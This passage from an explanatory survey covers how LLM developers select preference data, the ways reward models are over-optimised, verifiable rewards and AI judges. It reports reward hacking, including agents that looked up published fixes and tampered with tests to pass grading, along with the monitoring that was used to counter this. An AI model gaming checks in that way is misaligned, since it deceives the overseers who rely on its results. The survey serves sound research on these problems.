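| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 1 above | 34.6% |

The results are win rates adjusted for length. Pairs with narrow gaps did badly, probably because the two responses were too similar for the policy to learn much. The widest gap gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which Xiao and colleagues see as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may also have an obvious flaw that the policy seldom repeats, so the policy gains little by learning to avoid it.

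One proposal is to choose the best of all N samples but reject the worst of only five. With this rule, more samples improved the policies, up to a point. The worst of five is meant to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, however, it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 averages 2.75. The exact position of the rejected response may therefore matter less than avoiding the extreme.

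Researchers disagree about how much the two responses in a pair should differ in quality. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods maximize the difference and others look for fine distinctions. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, favours a large difference. Its developers had responses that the model could no longer improve by imitating, so they paired them with much worse ones and trained on the contrast. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO data includes 125,000 of these pairs, another 125,000 from a GPT judge that ranked answers by different models, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

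The quality of the chosen response also matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that DPO gives a policy no direct signal to move towards an excellent response that is missing from its pairs. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that better chosen responses produced better policies when the rejected response was suitable. Olmo 3's results don't contradict this, because a policy can learn to avoid certain faults in general from the contrast between two responses, even if neither is excellent.

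### Choosing prompts by difficulty

Scoring several responses also shows how hard a prompt is for the current policy. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) sorts prompts by whether all, some or none of the sampled responses succeed. It keeps those with mixed results and a limited share of the easy ones. It drops prompts with no successes because they are far beyond the model's ability and could add faulty reasoning to the data. For *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam, the developers sampled four solutions per question and kept the correct ones. They trained first on questions with four correct solutions, then on those with three, two and one.

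For GLM-4.5, Z.ai judged difficulty by response length, which takes less compute to measure. Removing the half of the prompts with the shortest responses improved results in mathematics and science by 2 to 4 percent. Sampling four responses to each remaining prompt added another 1 to 2 percent. A response can also be long because the model rambles, so length probably works best after other filters have removed repetitive samples.

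A prompt that a model fails on every attempt can still be useful later in training, or when the model gets more attempts. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Z.ai trained a smaller model on moderately difficult problems until its progress slowed. Z.ai then switched to problems that the model had failed in all of 8 tries but solved at least once in 512, and the model continued to improve. The performance of a model that kept training on moderately difficult problems levelled off. Z.ai used only problems with verified answers in the second stage, because a model can also fail every attempt when the reference answer is wrong.

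## When does selecting by reward score make the data worse?

A response can get the highest score because it is the best or because the reward model has overrated it. The more responses a developer samples, the more likely it is that the reward model has greatly overrated one of them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Over-optimisation occurs when a developer selects so strongly by score that true quality levels off or falls while scores keep rising.

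### How much of the highest score is error?

Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and a random error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how much of a high score is real:

```
expected quality above average
    = (score above average) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))
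```

If score and quality have a correlation of 0.5, quality accounts for a quarter of the variance in scores. On average, only a quarter of the winning response's lead in score then reflects higher quality, and the rest is error. The winner is still the best choice on the available information, and its expected quality keeps rising with the number of samples, so errors of this kind don't make the best of 100 worse on average than the best of 10.

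Data quality falls only if the highest scores are especially unreliable. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer is always better. It learns to reward length, and keeps rewarding it in answers much longer than any in its training data, where extra length no longer helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

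A rare fault can be harmless when the best-scoring response is chosen from a few samples but seriously degrade the data when it is chosen from many. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a fault that always earns it the top score, although its true quality is 2 standard deviations below average. For all other responses, score and quality have a correlation of 0.5.

| Responses per prompt | Chance that at least one has the fault | Average quality of the selected response (standard deviations above average) |
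|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.74 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.67 |

With 30 samples, the fault hardly matters, but with 1,000, picking a response at random would work better than picking by reward score. A test of the reward model on ordinary pairs would probably miss the fault, because only about one pair in 500 would contain it.

### The 2022 scaling law

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a great many responses, which would take too many human judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then selected responses with a proxy and measured the result with the gold model. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed a simple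 formula:

```
KL   = log N - (N-1)/N
d    = square root of KL
gain = d · (α - β·d)

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.
```

The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model. As N grows, the gain rises, peaks and then falls, until the selected responses are worse than random ones.

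The gain falls slowly after its peak because d grows very slowly with N. If the gain peaks at 30 samples, the formula predicts that 10 samples give 94 percent of the peak gain, 100 samples give 95 percent and 1,000 give 69 percent. The gain would reach zero at about 46,000 samples. A developer who samples 10 to 30 responses, as Meta did for Llama 3, therefore runs little risk from a single round of selection if the reward model is reasonably good. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

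Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, d · (α − β · log d), and moved the policy much further from its starting point to get the same gain. So a divergence that is safe for one method can be too large or needlessly small for the other.

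The gold model is also an imperfect judge of quality, and it can't reveal cases where people prefer a convincing wrong answer. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for DPO and similar methods, and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots. As N grew, selection more and more often favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high.

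Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that the pattern is general. Their theorem, named "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", states that as N grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. But this allows quality to keep rising, so over-optimisation is not inevitable.

The theorem also requires that quality itself change direction at most once as the score rises. Suppose responses are good (quality 1) if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and bad (quality 0) otherwise. The average quality of the selected response then rises from 0.40 with one sample to 0.60 with three, falls to 0.01 with 50, and approaches 1 with hundreds of thousands. Such a reward model would be strange, but a developer who finds one peak in average quality shouldn't assume there are no others.

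Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the outcome. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the original policy, the largest achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K. With few comparisons, stronger selection soon stops helping because the data doesn't contain enough information about which responses are best.

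They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they searched for the best N up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gains and log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact formula is uncertain. Gains proportional to M fitted much worse, at 57.1 percent. Under the proposed square-root rule, each tenfold increase in comparisons adds less than the one before. The rule still held when a third of the labels were randomly reversed, but nobody has yet tested it with human preferences.

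### Long answers and lost prompts

Length is the best-documented example of a quality that reward models overvalue. The English reward model that Wang and colleagues trained preferred the correct answer to the wrong one 84.6 percent of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8 percent of the time when the wrong answer was verbose. When the verbose wrong answer also had formatting such as headings and lists, accuracy fell to 54.9 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

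Selecting from a larger pool makes the problem worse. To enter the training data, a concise correct answer has to score higher than every wrong answer in the pool, so it is no more likely to be selected than to outscore any single one of them. The policy is then trained on the verbose winners and is likely to write longer answers in the next round. Informative answers are often longer, so length isn't always a misleading signal. But Gao and colleagues note that if a reward model rewards length itself, selection can produce longer answers that are no more informative.

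Selection can also make a dataset worse while improving its average response. Meta's strict code filter for Llama 3 lowered benchmark scores by removing too many hard prompts. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 easy prompts, whose answers pass the filter 90 percent of the time, and 1,000 hard prompts, whose answers pass 20 percent of the time. Filtering leaves 900 easy prompts and 200 hard ones, so the share of hard prompts falls from 50 to 18 percent. The policy is then trained on far fewer of the problems it handles badly.

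Keeping the best response to each prompt avoids losing hard prompts, but the best response to a hard prompt may still be wrong. Meta keeps the hard prompts and revises the answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own code didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran each program against generated tests and had the model fix the programs that failed. About 20 percent of solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision, so a filter that only discards failures would have lost them.

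### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which is a good guide for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select from 16 responses per prompt on seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. Accuracy on factual questions was the best predictor. All the responses came from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the correlation could differ for other policies.

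RewardBench 2 was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. In Malik and colleagues' experiment with 17 reward models, low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as the reward model suited the policy being trained.

The most important factor was whether the reward model and the policy shared a lineage, and sharing a pretrained model was not enough. The policy came from the Tulu project, which had fine-tuned Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The accurate reward models that failed to improve this policy started from Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same pretrained model. Changing the penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't close the gap, and other benchmarks also failed to predict it. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training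 recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, rather than use the finished reward model.

Wang and colleagues found an even clearer mismatch when they used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with three reward models and tested the results on Arena Hard.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's score on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 62.4 |
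| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Nvidia's older reward model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The multilingual reward model had the highest score on RM-Bench but produced the weakest of the three trained policies. JudgeBench correctly ranked the English model first but put the other two in the wrong order. A difference in lineage can't explain the gap between the English and multilingual models, because both started from the same model as the policy.

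One likely reason is that each policy was trained on the same prompts as its reward model, so the multilingual policy was trained on prompts in other languages but tested mostly in English. Another possible reason is that AI judges scored the tests. If these judges are also biased towards long answers, they would favour the policy trained with the English reward model, which has a stronger length bias. The experiment shows that a ranking on RM-Bench can be misleading, but not that accuracy on it is harmful.

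A benchmark that resembles the intended task can predict a policy's results much better than a general one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained a policy with each of 17 reward models and tested it on questions about different cultures. Accuracy on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variation in results, while accuracy on their own benchmark of cultural questions explained more than 60 percent. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report that a benchmark of individual users' preferences predicts results on personalized answers better than earlier benchmarks do. Both teams tested benchmarks they had built themselves, on tasks chosen to match those benchmarks, so independent tests would be valuable.

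### Selecting less strongly

The simplest remedy is to limit N. A developer can have people, or a slower and more accurate judge, rate a sample of responses that the reward model has already scored. The ratings show how quality changes with the score, which lets the developer calculate the expected quality for every N without training anything. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm for this. The method only works if the rated sample includes enough responses with very high scores, since selection will pick those.

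The work of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the limit should rise as data accumulates. The useful amount of divergence grows with the log of the number of comparisons, M, and the divergence of best-of-N grows with log N, so a developer who doubles M can roughly double N.

A developer can also regularise selection towards the original policy with soft best-of-N, which picks a response with probability proportional to exp(λ · score) instead of always taking the top one. The four answers to the question about the sky scored 3.4, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.1. With λ at 1, their chances of selection are 40, 27, 22 and 11 percent, and raising λ to 5 increases the top answer's chance to 84 percent. With many samples, soft best-of-N gives nearly the same result as rejection sampling in its original statistical sense.

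The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Khalaf and colleagues tested it with a reward model that was accurate except in the top 5 percent of scores, where it ranked responses backwards. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with the best λ produced responses about 10 percent better than ordinary best-of-N. This setup is artificial, and finding the best λ requires true ratings. The robot experiments tried four strengths of soft selection on 75 candidate actions. None was best for both safety and completing the task, and the researchers describe the benefit as modest.

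Regularisation also doesn't give the reward model any new information. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original policy had the same effect as stopping training early. It prevented some of the damage but didn't raise quality for a given amount of divergence from that policy.

### Adding information

A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. If two judges each independently overrate one response in 1,000, both will overrate the same response only once in a million. Reward models trained on the same comparisons or from the same language model are likely to share faults, so the real benefit is smaller. The developer also has to require approval from both judges, whereas Meta's rule for Llama 3 accepted approval from either, and then check that hard prompts remain in the data. Earlier research cited in *From Curiosity to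 Caution* (2026) found that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it, and running several models takes a lot of compute. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead proposes pessimism, which uses a single unmodified reward model and trusts its high scores less when there is reason to doubt them.

Length controls have worked less well. The most direct method subtracts a penalty for length, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction in DPO-type training didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models were especially likely to rely on simple features such as length.

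Better-balanced preference data can make a reward model less sensitive to length. Wang and colleagues' multilingual model was much better at rejecting long wrong answers than the English one, but it produced the weaker policy, so this ability is not enough to make a reward model useful. Meta had some success with a narrower approach to tone, using simple rules to remove or rebalance the excess emojis, exclamation marks and apologies it found in its data in early rounds.

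Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly, because they train the reward model on responses that it currently overrates. Gao and colleagues estimated that in reinforcement learning, if a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gain rises by β · d · log k. A second round adds 0.69 · β · d, but a sixth adds only 0.18 · β · d. Fresh comparisons do not remove ordinary random error, which is part of α.

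This is a prediction from a formula, not an experimental result, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) presents the diminishing gains as a finding. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Meta's six rounds for Llama 3 don't test it, because Meta changed the prompts, the policy and the data mixture at the same time. Gao and colleagues did show that new comparisons help more than repeating old ones. Training a reward model on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, while training it once on four times as many helped substantially.

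### The random-selection control

Unlike these remedies, the random-selection control that Lambert suggests directly tests whether the reward model is helping in a particular project. Its published code includes two versions for grade-school mathematics problems. The first trains one copy of the language model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt and another on a random response to each prompt. The second trains one copy on the highest-scoring responses overall and another on an equal number drawn at random from the whole pool.

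In the first comparison, both copies are trained on the same prompts, so any difference comes from the choice of responses. In the second, the highest-scoring responses may also come from easier prompts. A developer can separate the effect of the prompts from that of the responses by training another copy on random responses to the selected prompts. If this copy does worse than the one trained on random draws from the whole pool, selection made the mix of prompts worse. If it does as well as the copy trained on the highest-scoring responses, the reward model's choice of responses didn't help.

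The developer also needs to report results for easy and hard prompts separately, since a gain on one can hide a loss on the other. Small differences require repeated runs, because on a test of 1,000 questions with accuracy near 80 percent, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points. Repeating the comparison with 4, 10, 30 and 100 responses per prompt shows whether the advantage over random selection grows, levels off or disappears. If the copy trained on high-scoring responses reliably does worse than the copy trained on randomly selected ones, the developer should stop selecting with that reward model until new preference comparisons have corrected it.

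## Can checkers, rubrics and AI judges replace human comparisons?

New comparisons can correct a reward model, but a specialist may need several minutes for each one, so developers automate much of the work. A language model can label the pairs, a program can check the answers, or a judge model can assess the answers against written criteria.

### AI labels guided by human examples

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, so they verified at most 4 percent of the training data.

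The first stage ran for eight rounds. For each pair, a language model described the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, which qualities the user wanted, and how to judge the pair. Annotators then checked a selection of pairs and corrected the descriptions. They could use search engines and language models, and for code they had a language model run the program, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

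The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. For each human-labelled pair, they looked up similar pairs that nobody had verified, and took more of them where the reward model had done badly:

```
p = probability that the reward model gives to the human label
k = number of similar pairs to look up

k = 8                          if p is 0.5 or less
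k = 8 · (1 - p), rounded up    if p is above 0.5
```

Eight new pairs were added for each misjudged pair, but only one for a pair with p = 0.95. Several language models then voted on each new pair, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt.

The second stage involved no people. Language models relabelled the remaining pairs whose existing labels disagreed with the reward model from the first stage. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check, which about 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling.

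The best resulting model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental version on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. This raised the average to 88.6, so many of the public labels must have been wrong.

In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the researchers' starting model. They also tested the parts of the first round separately. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with plain AI labelling.

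A further test complicates this apparently strong evidence for human judgement. Liu and colleagues gave annotators different amounts of help and trained a reward model on each set of labels.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the AI-written descriptions | 72.1 | 1.1 |
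| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

People working unaided added little more than the language models did. Most of the benefit came from people who had tools and AI-written guidance. For the AI labelling, Liu and colleagues mention only example pairs and voting, not search or code execution, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from human judgement rather than from looking things up. They also suggest that their AI judges may have been too weak, and that newer ones might do better.

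Fully automatic labels have had mixed results. Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared several sources of labels by using each to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. The model's average win rate on two benchmarks was 40.3 percent before training. After training, it was 41.7 percent with UltraFeedback, a public AI-labelled collection, 47.1 percent with labels from a Skywork reward model, and 37.7 percent with labels from an ordinary language model prompted to act as a judge. AI judges also scored the benchmarks, so these figures don't show directly what people would prefer.

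### Programs as rewards

The checks that can label preference pairs can also serve directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it needs neither pairs nor a reward model. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang, Lee and colleagues sampled eight responses to each mathematics problem, gave a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and compared each response with the rest of its group:

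```
advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation
```

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't change the policy. Wang, Lee and colleagues therefore removed such problems after each pass through the data, but put back 10 percent of the unsolved ones and 1 percent of the easy ones in case the policy had changed.

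The same formula works with scores from a reward model. Training on preference pairs leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, and subtracting the group average removes it.

Nemotron-Cascade and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 show how far verifiable rewards now reach.

| Task | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether the final answer matches a known one |
| Competitive programming | Whether the program passes its tests |
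| Repairing real software | Whether failing tests now pass and passing tests still do |
| Using business tools | Whether a simulated database ends in the right state |
| Following precise instructions | Whether the answer is, say, one paragraph or under ten words |

Even within these fields, many tasks don't qualify. Wang, Lee and colleagues excluded proofs because a program that compares final answers can't check them. They also excluded multiple-choice questions because the policy can guess the answer. Microsoft AI started with 4.87 million code changes linked to reported problems in public software projects, but only 265,617 of them, about 5.5 percent, became tasks with a working environment and reliable tests.

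A policy can also pass a check without doing the task. Microsoft AI found that agents searched the internet or a project's version history for the published fix, and tampered with the tests. It restricted network access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. Some loopholes remained, such as altering the testing software, so it also had language models monitor the agents. For simple instructions, though, it found verifiable rewards harder to exploit than other rewards.

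### Yes/no questions drawn from written feedback

People can often tell whether an answer is clear or a program is readable, even though no simple test exists for either. *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback; Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turns such opinions into separate yes/no labels. It starts with Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Feedback, in which up to three people wrote a paragraph about each response. If a reviewer wrote that a program fixes the bug but should have comments on the changed line, the method would produce the labels "resolves the issue: yes" and "includes inline comments: no".

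A language model extracted these principles and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers discarded 2.2 percent because the quotation didn't plausibly match the feedback. They also dropped the 13.8 percent that the model had marked as partly fulfilled, because "partly" was too vague.

The strictest step kept a principle only if every other annotator of the response had mentioned something similar, as measured by a model that compares meanings. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers then checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict matched the extracted label in 88.9 percent of cases.

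The reward model reads a prompt, one response and one principle, then predicts "Yes" or "No":

```
reward = log P(Yes) - log P(No)
```

If the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the reward is 1.39. Like other single-answer labels, the score has a fixed zero point, where "Yes" and "No" are equally likely. The model can accept equivalent answers that a simple checker might reject, such as "3 hours" when the reference is "180 minutes".

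Wang and colleagues compared this approach with a Bradley-Terry model trained on Nvidia's comparisons of the same responses. They also built PrincipleBench, a test of 487 pairs that covers qualities such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition. It uses only labels that three annotators agreed on.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
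| Yes/no principles | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Yes/no principles, always asked about accuracy | 81.9% | 70.9% | – |
| Yes/no principles, with written reasoning | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |

The principles raised accuracy most on RM-Bench's hard pairs, from 64.2 to 80.5 percent. When a model scores an answer for accuracy, the answer's length and headings should affect the score less.

But the comparison somewhat favors the new model. The researchers chose the principle that best described each part of a benchmark, while the Bradley-Terry model was given no principle. When they used accuracy as the principle throughout, the new model's advantage shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0 on JudgeBench, but only from 5.1 to 3.4 on RM-Bench, so the training itself seems to have helped too. A developer using the model has to choose a principle for every prompt, and a poor choice would lose some of the benefit.

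The method still depends on people, who wrote the original feedback. Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable but discards most observations that only one careful reader made, such as spotting a subtle bug.

### Judges that write before they decide

In Wang and colleagues' tests, scalar reward models took less than a tenth of a second per task and generative ones took more than ten seconds. Suppose a developer samples 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and scores them one at a time. The 300,000 judgements would take about eight hours at a tenth of a second each, but about 35 days at ten seconds each. Developers can run many judgements in parallel, but they still pay for the computation.

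Developers usually train a generative reward model by reinforcement learning. The model writes several assessments of the same example and is rewarded for those whose final verdict matches the known label. The extra reasoning helps most when an answer has to be worked out. In the table above, reasoning raised the yes/no model's JudgeBench score from 76.3 to 81.4 percent, and its score on the coding part from 81.0 to 90.5 percent.

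On PrincipleBench, however, the reasoning version did worse than every scalar model tested. Its accuracy was 84.4 percent on clarity and 82.1 percent on repetition, compared with 90.6 and 100 percent for the version that answered immediately. Wang and colleagues suspect that these judges put too much weight on correctness, a bias inherited from the reasoning models they start from. If so, longer reasoning helps least with qualities other than correctness, which is where developers most need a substitute for human judgment.

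The order of two answers can also sway judges that compare them directly. RewardAnything-8B, an open generative model, picked the right answer in 77.1 percent of JudgeBench pairs when that answer came first and in 65.1 percent when it came second. It picked the right answer in both orders for only 62.6 percent of pairs. Judging each answer separately, as the yes/no models do, avoids this problem.

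### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues had already found that rewarding a judge only for its verdict can make its reasons worse. In November 2026, two papers from overlapping teams proposed ways to train a judge's reasons as well as its verdict.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to list criteria, pick the better answer on each one or call a tie, and then choose an overall winner. A judge rewarded only for the last step can choose an answer for its length or style and fill in the criteria to match. To prevent this, they trained a separate small model to compare two answers on a single criterion, without seeing the judge's other criteria or its final choice. Part of the judge's reward depended on agreeing with this model. They also used high-quality lists of criteria to reinforce the parts of the judge's assessments that fitted them.

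They tested the judges on HelpSteer3, using a language model to turn the annotators' written feedback into reference assessments.

| Training | Correct overall verdict | Criteria that match people's | Correct verdict on a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example assessments | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Then rewarded for the overall verdict only | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Then rewarded for the reasons too | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

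Training on verdicts alone made the judge more accurate overall but less accurate on the individual criteria. Rewarding the reasons improved all three measures, though most of the criteria still didn't match the ones people had used. A checking model with 4 billion parameters, trained for this task, worked better than a 32-billion-parameter model without that training.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to start from the differences between two answers. The judge lists them and marks each as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as decorative formatting. It then derives criteria from the material differences, applies them and picks a winner. For the training examples, a language model wrote the criteria after seeing the prompt and the list of differences, but not the answers. This made it harder to invent criteria to justify a choice already made.

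The reward multiplies two parts, so a wrong verdict earns nothing and a right verdict earns more if the evidence is good:

```
reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)
         · (total match with the reference evidence / number of reference items)
```

Suppose the reference contains three items and the judge makes five claims. Only the first three claims count, and each can match only one item. If two of them match, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, a correct verdict scores (0.9 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.5. The limit on claims stops the judge from listing every difference it can find; without it, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

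After fine-tuning, 10.8 percent of this judge's verdicts on HelpSteer3 were right but lacked the proper evidence. Training on verdicts alone raised this share to 22.5 percent, while training with the new reward lowered it to 4.6 percent. A language model prepared the reference evidence here too, so these figures partly measure agreement with that model's reading of the human feedback.

Better reasons also seem to produce somewhat better training data. The Qwen model from the earlier DPO comparison reached average win rates of 48.8 and 48.7 percent with labels from the 8-billion-parameter judges, compared with 47.1 percent with labels from the Skywork reward model. The gain is small, and the judges are much slower than the reward model.

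Chen, Huang and colleagues describe their judge as better than all open reward models, but they didn't compare it with Skywork-Reward-V2. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which is scalar, averages 94.6 on the two benchmarks they used, RewardBench and RM-Bench, while their judge averages 81.1. A developer with enough well-filtered pairs may therefore not need a judge that writes anything. The gap doesn't show that scalar models are inherently better, because the Skywork model was trained on several hundred times as many pairs.

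### What recent models use

Three recent reports describe different divisions of labour between people and machines.

| Model | Checkable tasks | Other tasks | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | Programs | Scalar reward model | About 46,000 of the 82,000 training pairs |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Programs, with some AI judges | Reward model and AI judges | All of the reward model's preference data |
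| DeepSeek-V4 | Programs | The policy judges answers with rubrics | A small set of annotations |

#### Nemotron-Cascade

Wang, Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade in stages, first with a reward model, then with verifiable rewards for instruction following, mathematics, code and software repair. The results for the 8-billion-parameter version show what each kind of reward contributed.

| After which stage | Arena Hard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
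|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| Reward model | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Checked instructions | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Checked mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Code and software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

Arena Hard measures general answer quality, IFEval measures precise instruction following, AIME measures competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench measures programming. The reward-model stage raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.5 points, more than all the later stages combined, although its prompts included no mathematics or competitive programming. In an early experiment that did include mathematics prompts, the AIME score fell by 2 percent, probably because the reward model scores such answers less reliably than a program does.

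Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to this stage making answers less wordy and repetitive, which left more of the length limit for useful reasoning. The stage also capped responses at 12,000 tokens, and unfinished ones usually scored badly. A simple length penalty might therefore have produced some of the same improvement, and the experiment doesn't show that human preferences taught the model to program.

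The same stage lowered IFEval by 20.7 points. The reward model favoured answers that people generally like, even when they broke an exact instruction, and a program then had to repair the damage. Since that program ignores the quality of the writing, the researchers combined the two rewards for the dedicated reasoning models:

```
reward = 0                                  if the answer breaks the instruction
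       = 1 + sigmoid(standardised score)    if it follows the instruction
```

The standardised score is the reward model's score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A compliant answer of average quality gets 1.5, and one that is one standard deviation above average gets 1.73. An excellent answer that breaks the instruction gets 0.

#### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI relies more on people for general quality. Its reward model takes several answers at once and predicts the score from 1 to 5 that annotators would give each one. Scores for later answers in the list are noisier, so Microsoft AI runs the model once per answer, putting a different answer first each time, and uses only the first answer's score. Each answer's reward is the predicted probability that annotators would give it a 5.

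Microsoft AI supplements its reward model with AI judges because it can change their instructions without collecting new data or retraining. For factual questions, for example, a judge compares the answer with a reference and assesses how confident it sounds. Confident correct answers get the highest reward, confident wrong answers get the lowest, and admissions of ignorance get a neutral reward. Annotators don't have to compare pairs of answers, but someone still has to decide how much to reward each outcome.

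The AI judges had their own biases. Rubrics tended to make answers longer and more heavily styled, so Microsoft AI used the human-trained reward model and a program that checks length to counter this. For style, grading answers as having major, minor or no problems worked better than using finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt. The coarse grades left the judge room to interpret the guidance and were harder for the policy to exploit.

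Human preferences were also a poor guide to safety. The reward model gave a score of at least 3 to 87.8 percent of the answers that violated the safety policy. Microsoft AI therefore gave the lowest possible reward to any answer that a safety judge rejected, regardless of its other scores.

#### DeepSeek-V4

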